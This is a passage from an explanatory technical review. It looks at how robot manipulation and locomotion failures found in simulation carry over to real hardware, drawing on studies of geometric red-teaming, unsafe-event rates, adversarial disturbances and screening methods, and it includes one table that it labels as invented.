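Unlike the rover and the car, the robot arm in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had to handle objects. A program searches for small changes to an object's shape that make the arm fail. It moves selected points on the object's surface, adjusts the rest of the mesh smoothly to match, and tests the arm's control policy on the new shape in Isaac Gym. It then keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates and changes them further.

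The team then 3D-printed four of these shapes: two versions of a USB plug, a mustard bottle and a screwdriver. One robot arm tried to insert the plugs into a socket from varying starting positions, and another tried to pick up the bottle and the screwdriver.

| Deformed object | Success with normal shape | Success with deformed shape | Trials per shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB plug, version 1 | 90% | 22.5% | 40 |
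| USB plug, version 2 | 90% | 55% | 40 |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | 20 |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% | 20 |

For the plugs, simulation predicted roughly how much worse the policy would do. The simulated success rates of 25% and 45% both lie within the 95% confidence intervals of the real rates (11% to 38% and 38% to 71%).

This result is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison because the real plug had the same shape as the one used for collisions in simulation. The simulator computed collisions on convex pieces, and the team printed the plugs from those same pieces. This removes a common source of artifacts, but few laboratories can do the same because their robots handle objects that already exist.

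The team also trained new versions of the insertion policy on the deformed plugs, entirely in simulation. On the real robot, these versions succeeded in 90% of trials with the first plug and 82.5% with the second. The deformed plugs therefore fitted the socket, and most of the original failures were due to the policy. Testing a second policy on the same object is a useful control when a laboratory suspects that a candidate is physically impossible.

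These four shapes do not yield a general reproduction rate, because they were selected from the results of searches that covered 22 household objects for grasping alone. Even if the team had drawn four shapes at random and all four had failed on the robot, the 95% confidence interval for the reproduction rate would run from 40% to 100%. All four had also done badly in simulation, and the team printed no deformed shapes that the simulated policy had handled well, so the results can't be used to calculate a discard rate or enrichment.

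The number of failures that reproduced also depends on the criterion. In the search, a shape counted as a catastrophic failure if it cut the success rate to half the normal value or less. By that standard, three of the four failures reproduced. The exception was the second plug, which succeeded 55% of the time, when half its normal rate would be 45%. A criterion that required only one failure would be useless here, because the normal plug failed 10% of the time and would have a more than 98% chance of failing at least once in 40 trials.

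Goel and colleagues caution that their success with a plug that has to fit within about a millimetre may not carry over to other tasks and objects. They used only one physics engine, so the results do not show whether a second would have helped. A second engine could hardly have raised the reproduction rate for these four shapes, but it might have rejected some of them.

### Failed tasks and unsafe events

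A simulator can predict how often a robot fails at its task and still be wrong about how often it does damage. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded both for a Franka arm in simulation and in reality. The first task was to take an object out of cluttered tableware, and the second was to open a cabinet drawer. A run counted as unsafe if the robot dropped an object or knocked one over, whether or not it completed the task.

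They tested three policies on both tasks, in a standard scene and in scenes where the target object had a different colour or the objects were in different positions. Each of the 12 combinations had 30 simulated and 30 real runs. The table combines the results for the three policies, so each number is out of 90 runs.

| Scenes | Failed tasks, simulation | Failed tasks, robot | Unsafe runs, simulation | Unsafe runs, robot |
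|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, standard | 33 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter, changed | 49 | 41 | 0 | 53 |
| Drawer, standard | 67 | 65 | 27 | 29 |
| Drawer, changed | 80 | 80 | 19 | 37 |

The numbers of failed tasks were close, at 229 in simulation and 226 on the robot, but the robot had far more unsafe runs, with 123 compared to 46 in simulation. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for unsafe runs.

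The drawer results show that similar totals can hide large differences. With changed scenes, the policy π0.5 was unsafe in 4 simulated and 19 real runs, while GR00T N1.6 was unsafe in 9 simulated and 4 real runs. A laboratory that relied on the simulator would have misjudged which policy was unsafe in more real runs.

The gap was most striking in the changed clutter scenes, where more than half of the real runs were unsafe, compared with none of the simulated ones. No policy had an unsafe clutter run in the simulated benchmark, so a search for toppled tableware would have returned no candidates. The physics could explain the difference, but so could the scoring, because a program checked the objects' states at every step in simulation, while a person judged the real runs. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately.

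These rates describe groups of runs, so they do not show whether any particular simulated accident would recur. Counting each combination as one candidate gives a rough answer. All six drawer combinations had at least one unsafe run in simulation and at least one on the robot, a reproduction rate of 100%. However, four of the six clutter combinations also had unsafe runs on the robot, despite having none in simulation. Enrichment is therefore only 1.2, because 10 of the 12 combinations were unsafe on the robot. The criterion is also very easy to meet, since a single accident in 30 runs makes a combination count as unsafe.

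### Legged robots

Tests on legged robots can reproduce only some kinds of simulated failure, partly because a fall can damage the machine. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second neural network to make a walking controller fail. They tested this approach on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and one of the controllers they targeted had been used in an underground robotics competition. The attacking network could push the simulated robot, falsify its orientation estimate or change its commanded walking speed and direction.

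The team tried to keep these disturbances realistic during the search so that they would have fewer implausible failures to remove afterwards. They limited how large each disturbance could be and how fast it could change. Without a further constraint on smoothness, the network learned to jump between the largest positive and negative values, which real orientation errors rarely do. Rerunning such a failure in another engine might well not have screened it out, since abrupt disturbances can topple a robot in any engine.

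Shi and colleagues confirmed on the real ANYmal that the controller was vulnerable to such attacks. They left out the pushes because they could control external forces only in simulation. False orientation readings and commands are much easier to reproduce because a program can send them to the controller as numbers. The failures that are easiest to transfer to hardware therefore tend to be those that don't require physical contact with the outside world, as with the rover's image noise.

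Later work extends this to humanoids. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven safety filters, which are programs that correct a robot's movements to prevent collisions. For every filter, they reproduced simulated collisions on a Unitree G1 humanoid in selected scenes. As with the printed objects, because the cases were selected, they show that simulated failures can happen on physical robots but not what share of them do.

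A fall can also happen on hardware but never in simulation. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), the humanoid robot Digit fell backwards whenever its operators told it to walk backwards. The researchers adjusted their simulator to match recordings from the robot but found no settings that reproduced the fall. The robot still fell the same way when it ran policies trained further in the adjusted simulator.

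Adding the falls to the recordings did not help, because a robot that has lost its balance can fall in many different ways. The policy's erratic commands added to this variation. Training episodes had ended once the simulated robot could no longer recover, so the policy had rarely been trained on such states. When deciding whether a simulated fall has been reproduced, it is better to compare the moments before the robot loses its balance, because comparing the whole fall would reject many genuine matches.

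### The cost of physical trials

The track test has the most detailed record of the labor involved. About eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and calibrate the equipment. About 25 runs, at 10 to 15 minutes each, took another half day. If all eight stayed for the runs, the total was about 64 hours of work, or more than two and a half hours per run. Half of that total went to setup, so another run of the same scene takes much less work than a run of a new one.

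Smaller robots are less demanding but still need attention. The rover required manual setup, a reset for every run, and someone to watch its battery. Testing the original policies on the printed objects took about 200 trials for just four deformed shapes, plus printing time.

In *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R)* (2026), World Labs, which builds simulations of real robot tasks, ran 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones on each version of a policy for handing over a cube. The company recommends using simulated trials to decide which versions to test on the robot. It supports this use by reporting that policies that did better in simulation also did better on the robot. It also reports that policies failed at similar cube positions in both, which is closer to the evidence needed for screening individual failures.

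The robot time saved by screening in simulation depends on how common real failures are. For the rover, finding 100 real failures would take about 124 runs with patterns chosen at random and 105 with patterns that had failed in Gazebo. For the car, if 8% of all tests were unsafe on the track, finding each unsafe test would take about 13 runs chosen at random, or two to three hours at the track's pace. Choosing from the simulated failures would reduce that to 1.6 runs, or about 20 minutes. The time saved would easily justify the simulation for the car, but perhaps not for the rover.

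Properly measuring how well a screen works takes more robot time than using it. Testing 30 candidates that passed the screen and 30 that did not, with five trials each, would take 300 trials, or 50 to 75 hours at the pace of the track test, excluding setup. A laboratory could start with one trial per candidate, which would give a first estimate of enrichment in a fifth of the robot time, and then repeat only a random subset. This would provide less information about how often each candidate fails.

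### Results side by side

The table compares the four studies whose counts appear in the previous sections. "Screen" is a loose term here, since in every study it means ordinary runs in one simulator.

| System | Screen used | Rejected candidates tried on hardware? | Reproduction rate | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover with image noise | Failure in a Gazebo run | Yes, about 30 patterns | 95% of comparisons | 1.3 in the sample, about 1.2 for all patterns |
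| Self-driving car | Unsafe in one simulated run | Yes, 5 cases | 5 of 8 runs | 2.4 over the 23 runs, very uncertain for all tests |
| Robot arms with printed objects | Low success rate in Isaac Gym | No | 3 of 4 shapes, if success has to fall by half | Cannot be calculated |
| Robot arm with clutter and drawers | At least one unsafe run in 30 | Yes, 6 combinations | 6 of 6 combinations | 1.2 |

The reproduction rates are high, but in the two systems with the highest rates, rejected candidates also often failed on hardware (most of them in one system and nearly half in the other). Only the car had both a low failure rate among rejected candidates and a clearly higher rate among accepted ones, and its result is based on seven cases.

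## Which real failures a screen throws away

A real failure can miss its robot trial because the search never finds it or because the screen rejects it. Only rejected failures count towards the discard rate, and only a change to the screen can recover them. The two losses compound, so if a search finds half of a policy's real failures and the screen rejects 40% of those, at most 30% of the policy's real failures reach the robot.

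When a policy succeeds in a simulator but fails in the same scene on the robot, a search in that simulator would have missed the failure, and a screen would have rejected it. The 28 comparisons in which the rover failed on the physical track but succeeded in Gazebo are rejections, because the search for noise patterns didn't use Gazebo. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* names friction, lighting and sensor noise as possible causes, though the tighter physical track could explain many of the 28. The self-driving car's unsafe run in a case that had been safe in simulation is a failure the search missed, because the same simulator had supplied all the cases.

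### A digital twin with a heavy bin

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared a low-cost robot arm with its digital twin. It tested four learned policies and an agent in which a language model writes code and uses one of those policies for grasping. Each attempted 45 table layouts once in the twin and once on the real arm. Of the 225 pairs of attempts, 57 succeeded in the twin and failed on the robot, and 10 did the reverse. The numbers of pairs that succeeded in both or failed in both can be calculated from the success counts.

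| | Fails on the robot | Succeeds on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in the twin | 89 | 10 |
| Succeeds in the twin | 57 | 69 |

If the twin had been the second simulator in a screen, 90% of the failures that passed would have reproduced, compared with 65% of all pairs. That is an enrichment of 1.4, and the discard rate would have been 39%. The layouts did not come from a search for failures, so the figures for actual candidates could differ.

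Some of the 57 pairs show how a badly rebuilt scene can make simulated and real results differ. The real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm moved it more easily, and a run failed if the bin moved more than half an inch. The policy GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated runs but only three of nine real ones. Five of the agent's 16 real failures came from knocking the bin. The twin also shrank many of the larger objects to between 0.7 and 0.9 of their real size, which probably made them easier to grasp and place.

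Suppose a search in a simulator with the correct bin mass finds that the arm pushes the bin aside. In a second simulator, where the bin is mistakenly too heavy, it stays put, so the screen rejects a real failure. Control scenes won't reveal the mistake, as with any rebuild that makes a task easier. Weighing and measuring the real objects is an easy precaution.

The wrong mass and sizes are only part of the explanation. The learned policies were trained in the twin and had never encountered the room with the real arm, so they may succeed in the twin partly because it is familiar. A laboratory that searches for failures elsewhere and then screens them in the policy's training simulator could discard real failures for the same reason.

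*Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) compared two ways of rebuilding the same scenes, using two policies and five tasks. Simulated scores differed from real ones by an average of 7 percentage points when people carefully set the scale and physical properties, and by 17.5 points with a default open-source procedure. The careful version was consistent with the real score in nine of the ten combinations of policy and task, and the default version in five. Geometry, scale, physics and background all changed together, so the comparison does not show which matters most. Because it used average scores, it also does not show how many individual failures each version would have rejected.

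### Failures that need exact conditions

A screen can also reject a real failure because its reruns rarely recreate the conditions that cause it. Suppose a can catches on the rim of a basket only when the basket stands within a 4-millimetre band. On the real workbench, a bracket holds the basket inside that band, so the can catches every time. A screen that shifts the basket at random over 20 millimetres reproduces the failure in a fifth of its reruns. If the pass rule requires at least three failures in five reruns, the screen rejects this failure 94% of the time.

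The evidence for this route comes from simulations. The driving simulators in the MultiSim study tended to disagree near the boundary between roads where the network failed and roads where it succeeded. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found similar errors in learned world models, which predict future camera images from a robot's actions. When the basket moved, the models missed transitions between success and failure. No hardware test has yet isolated a real failure that a screen rejected because its range of friction or geometry was too narrow.

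The three-in-five rule would discard most failures that are rare across policy seeds even if the simulator were perfect. If a robot drops a glass in 5% of runs, that candidate passes about 0.1% of the time.

Averaging over lighting conditions can also discard real failures. If a policy fails only in low sun from a window, and one of 20 simulated conditions includes that sun, the screen rejects a failure that could happen every sunny afternoon. This example is an inference, but *The virtual lands of Oz* (2020) describes a similar case from a field test of a weeding robot called Oz. The robot lost its direction in a real field where many consecutive plants had not grown. The simulated rows had gaps of only two or three plants, too short to cause the error. The underlying fault still appeared in simulation, because uneven virtual ground also made the robot lose sight of the row.

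### Effects that one simulator lacks

In another field test, Oz ended its mission more than 1.5 metres beyond the markers at the edge of the field. The company that makes it traced this to skidding, which had caused an error in the robot's estimate of how far it had travelled. The Gazebo-based simulator modelled skidding poorly and never reproduced the failure. It also missed a fault in which the robot detected one red marker as two, because the simulated images were too clean. If another simulator had modelled either effect well and found the failure, a screen in the Gazebo-based simulator would have rejected that failure.

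Real failures have been observed to disappear in simulators that lack the relevant effect. For robot arms, it is still an inference that one engine can reproduce a real failure when a second does not. A likely example is a peg that jams under hard contact but slides in under soft contact.

A second engine can also turn a failure into a false success. In some of LingBot-VA's successes, for example, an ejected can landed back in its basket. A policy whose real grip is too weak could also pass a task if simulated objects stick to the gripper. Zhou and colleagues found objects stuck to an open gripper. In one episode, a plate rose 10 centimetres on a single finger, and in another, a drill hung from a finger beyond the edge of the table.

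The evidence that these false successes cause wrongful rejections is incomplete, because nobody has traced one to a rejected candidate that then failed on hardware. Sticking may also cause more failures than successes, since removing the flagged episodes slightly raised both policies' scores in that test. The policies probably often failed because they could not let go of the object.

The success check can also make the screen reject a real failure, even when the physics is correct. Song and colleagues examined a task in which a robot has to shake a bottle, but the check only requires a 3-centimetre lift. Suppose the robot's grip is too weak, and the bottle slips at once in the first engine but only after the lift in the second. The second run counts as a success, so the screen rejects the candidate failure.

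A screen can also discard real failures by requiring too close a match. In another comparison in *WorldFailBench*, the reference run failed while placing an object, but a world model predicted a failure during transport. A screen that accepts any failure would keep this candidate, but one that requires the same type of failure would reject it. Hickok compared a policy trained on real data with one trained in the twin and found that when both failed at matched tasks, the type of failure was the same in only 47% of cases. Those were different policies with different starting positions, so agreement should be higher in a screen, but requiring an exact match would probably still discard some real failures. Recording the type of failure in every rerun and comparing it with the hardware result later is safer.

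### Faults that survive in simple simulators

Many software faults do not depend on accurate physics. *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, 2018) examined the conditions needed to trigger each of 228 fixed bugs in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, small planes and ground vehicles.

| Condition | Bugs that need it |
|---|---|
| Particular physical hardware | 10 |
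| Events that happen at the same time | 13 |
| Environmental factors, such as wind or obstacles | 22 |
| A particular software configuration | 81 |

At least 183 of the 228 bugs (80%) need no special hardware, simultaneous events or environmental factors, even if no bug falls into more than one of the first three groups. In one, a missing line of code made the command to release the parachute also start a motor test. In another, repeating the command to enable the motors when they were already enabled prevented the operator from enabling them again later. Such errors should persist in any simulator that runs the same software, because a different contact model does not change the faulty code.

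A rebuilt test can miss the 81 bugs that need a particular configuration if its settings differ from the original's. For example, the parachute bug appears only if the software includes the parachute feature. If an engineer runs the second simulator with default settings, the bug disappears even though its cause has nothing to do with physics. For a learned policy, the corresponding settings include the image size, the control rate and any limits on the motor commands.

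The 80% figure does not mean that a screen would keep 80% of real failures. Timperley and colleagues often could not tell whether a bug had first appeared in flight or in simulation, and simple bugs may be easier to report and correct, and so be overrepresented. They also classified bugs mainly by reading the code changes, and ran the faulty version only in some cases. ArduPilot is handwritten software for vehicles that seldom handle objects, whereas failures of a grasping policy often depend on contact. When a policy misunderstands an instruction and reaches for the wrong object, the failure is more like an ArduPilot bug and is likely to persist in another engine.

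The Oz study compared simulation directly with field tests. The field tests exposed five faults, and the simulation reproduced three of them, one only after the researchers improved its success check. A screen would therefore discard two of the five faults, but those two caused only three of the 23 failures in the field, or 13%. A problem with turning at the end of a row caused 15.

A laboratory should decide whether to count every occurrence of a failure or only separate faults. Counting occurrences shows how often the failures that the screen misses would happen in ordinary use, if the trials reflect that use. Counting separate faults shows how many the engineers would leave unrepaired. A search often returns dozens of versions of the same fault, so rejecting one version may not matter if others pass the screen.

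### Trying some of the rejected candidates

Suppose a search returns 200 candidates and 60 pass the screen. To estimate the discard rate, the laboratory tries random samples of 20 candidates that passed and 10 that did not. The results below are invented.

| | Candidates | Tried on the robot | Failed there | Estimated real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 60 | 20 | 16 | 48 |
| Rejected | 140 | 10 | 2 | 28 |
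| All | 200 | 30 | 18 | 76 |

The screen discarded an estimated 28 of 76 real failures, or 37%. The reproduction rate is 80% for candidates that passed and 38% for all candidates, so enrichment is 80 / 38 ≈ 2.1. The raw rate of 18 failures in 30 trials, or 60%, overstates the overall rate because two thirds of the trials went to candidates that had passed, which make up only 30% of the list. Using it would understate enrichment as 1.3.

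With two failures in ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the share of rejected candidates that are real failures runs from 2.5% to 56%, or from about 4 to 78 of the 140. If the estimate of 48 real failures among the passing candidates is right, the discard rate could be anywhere from 7% to 62%, with enrichment falling from 3.1 to 1.3 across that range. Even if none of the ten had failed, the interval would still allow up to 43 real failures among the rejected candidates.

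If the laboratory tested 40 rejected candidates and eight failed, the estimated discard rate would still be 37%, but its interval would narrow to between 21% and 51%. If the laboratory can run only 30 trials, it could instead test six candidates that passed the screen and 24 that it rejected. That would reduce the standard error of the discard rate from about 15 to 11 percentage points, but the laboratory would expect to confirm only about 10 real failures instead of 18.

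The sample of rejected candidates has to be random. If engineers pick the ones that look most plausible, they will probably overestimate how many real failures the screen discards. The person who judges the trials should also not know which candidates passed the screen.

### Looser rules for severe failures

One remedy is to loosen the pass rule. In the earlier example with three engines and independent artifacts, accepting a failure that persists in at least one engine, instead of all three, reduces the discard rate from 49% to 1%. But the reproduction rate falls from 89% to 39%, so each confirmed failure takes about 2.6 robot trials instead of 1.1. The extra trials are reasonable for failures that could injure somebody, but hard to justify for dropped cans.

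A rule based on frequency is especially doubtful for unsafe events. Peng and colleagues found almost no correlation between how often policies behaved unsafely in simulation and how often they did so on the robot, but the same unsafe behaviour could appear in both. GR00T N1.6, for example, knocked over an object before opening a drawer both in simulation and in reality. A laboratory could therefore pass any severe failure that occurs at least once in the reruns, or send all severe candidates straight to hardware. If 12 of the 140 rejected candidates were severe, the second option would add 12 first trials.

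Those trials need precautions, such as a foam dummy in place of a person. Slowing the arm down would make a test safer but could also remove the failure. A looser rule also cannot recover a failure that never occurs in the second simulator, such as the accidents in the changed clutter scenes of the same study.

### Ranking in place of rejection

A laboratory can avoid a fixed cutoff by ranking all candidates and testing as many as time allows. The ranking can combine the estimated probability that a failure is real with the harm it would do. A candidate with a 10% chance of being real and a harm score of 20 would then come before one with an 80% chance and a harm score of 1. Assigning harm scores requires judgement, but so does choosing a fixed cutoff, which treats all failures as equally harmful.

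Ranking the candidates can still lose real failures, because those at the bottom of the list may never get a trial. The laboratory can reserve some trials for a random sample of the candidates that would otherwise go untested. At the reproduction rates in the invented example, 50 trials of passing candidates would confirm an expected 40 real failures. Moving ten of those trials to rejected candidates would lower the expected total to 34. The laboratory would confirm six fewer failures on average, but it would learn something about what its screen discards and might find a fault that none of the passing candidates contains.

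### Learning which simulated behaviours transfer

The transferability approach, introduced by Koos, Mouret and Doncieux in 2012, uses a few hardware trials to learn where a simulator can be trusted. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux explain it in *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) with a four-legged robot whose gait depends on two numbers. They first searched in the Bullet simulator for the gait that covered the most ground in ten seconds. The best gaits from ten searches covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 millimetres on the real robot.

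Only two numbers varied, so 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot were enough to map the whole range. The simulated map had four main regions of good performance, while the real one seemed to have only one. Many gaits still worked well in both. The simulator was accurate for part of the range, which suggested learning where that part ends instead of trying to correct the simulator everywhere.

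A transferability function uses a description of a simulated behaviour to estimate how closely the real behaviour will match the simulated one. Mouret and colleagues described each gait by the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading. They measured the match by comparing the simulated and real paths. A genetic algorithm then searched for gaits that covered a lot of ground and were likely to transfer. Every 20 generations, they tried the gait that differed most from the others on the real robot and used the result to update the estimate.

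For untested gaits, they used inverse distance weighting, an average in which similar tested behaviours count more. A laboratory could do the same for candidate failures, with tᵢ equal to 1 if tested candidate i failed on the robot and 0 if it did not:

estimate = Σ (tᵢ / dᵢ²) / Σ (1 / dᵢ²)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the descriptions of the new candidate and candidate i, and squaring it is one common choice. Suppose two failures that reproduced are at distances 1 and 2 from the new candidate, and one that did not reproduce is at distance 2. The estimate is (1 + 0.25) / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 83%.

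With about ten robot trials per search, the approach found gaits that performed almost equally well in simulation and reality. These gaits also carried the real robot farther than those from any alternative, including direct optimization on the robot with 20 trials. Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting where a simulator fails is easier than predicting performance, because a simple sign may be enough. For example, if a simulated robot jumps unrealistically high when it hits the ground, its height alone shows that the gait will not transfer. For the can and basket, useful signs might be the object's peak speed, the deepest reported overlap and how much the result changes with friction.

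The approach has not been tested as a screen for failures. A designer needs only one good gait and can ignore every region where the simulator is unreliable. The gait that Mouret and colleagues' search found was good enough without being the best possible. A tester who ignores the same regions may miss real failures there, so a strict threshold on estimated transferability would add a new way of wrongly rejecting real failures.

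Ten trials may also be too few for a robot arm, whose scenes vary in many more ways than a gait with two settings. A good description reduces the number of trials needed, but one that omits the decisive property will make the estimate wrong. The 30 trials in the invented example could serve as a first training set without any additional trials. They would have to include rejected candidates, because a model trained only on candidates that passed would learn little about the failures the screen throws away.
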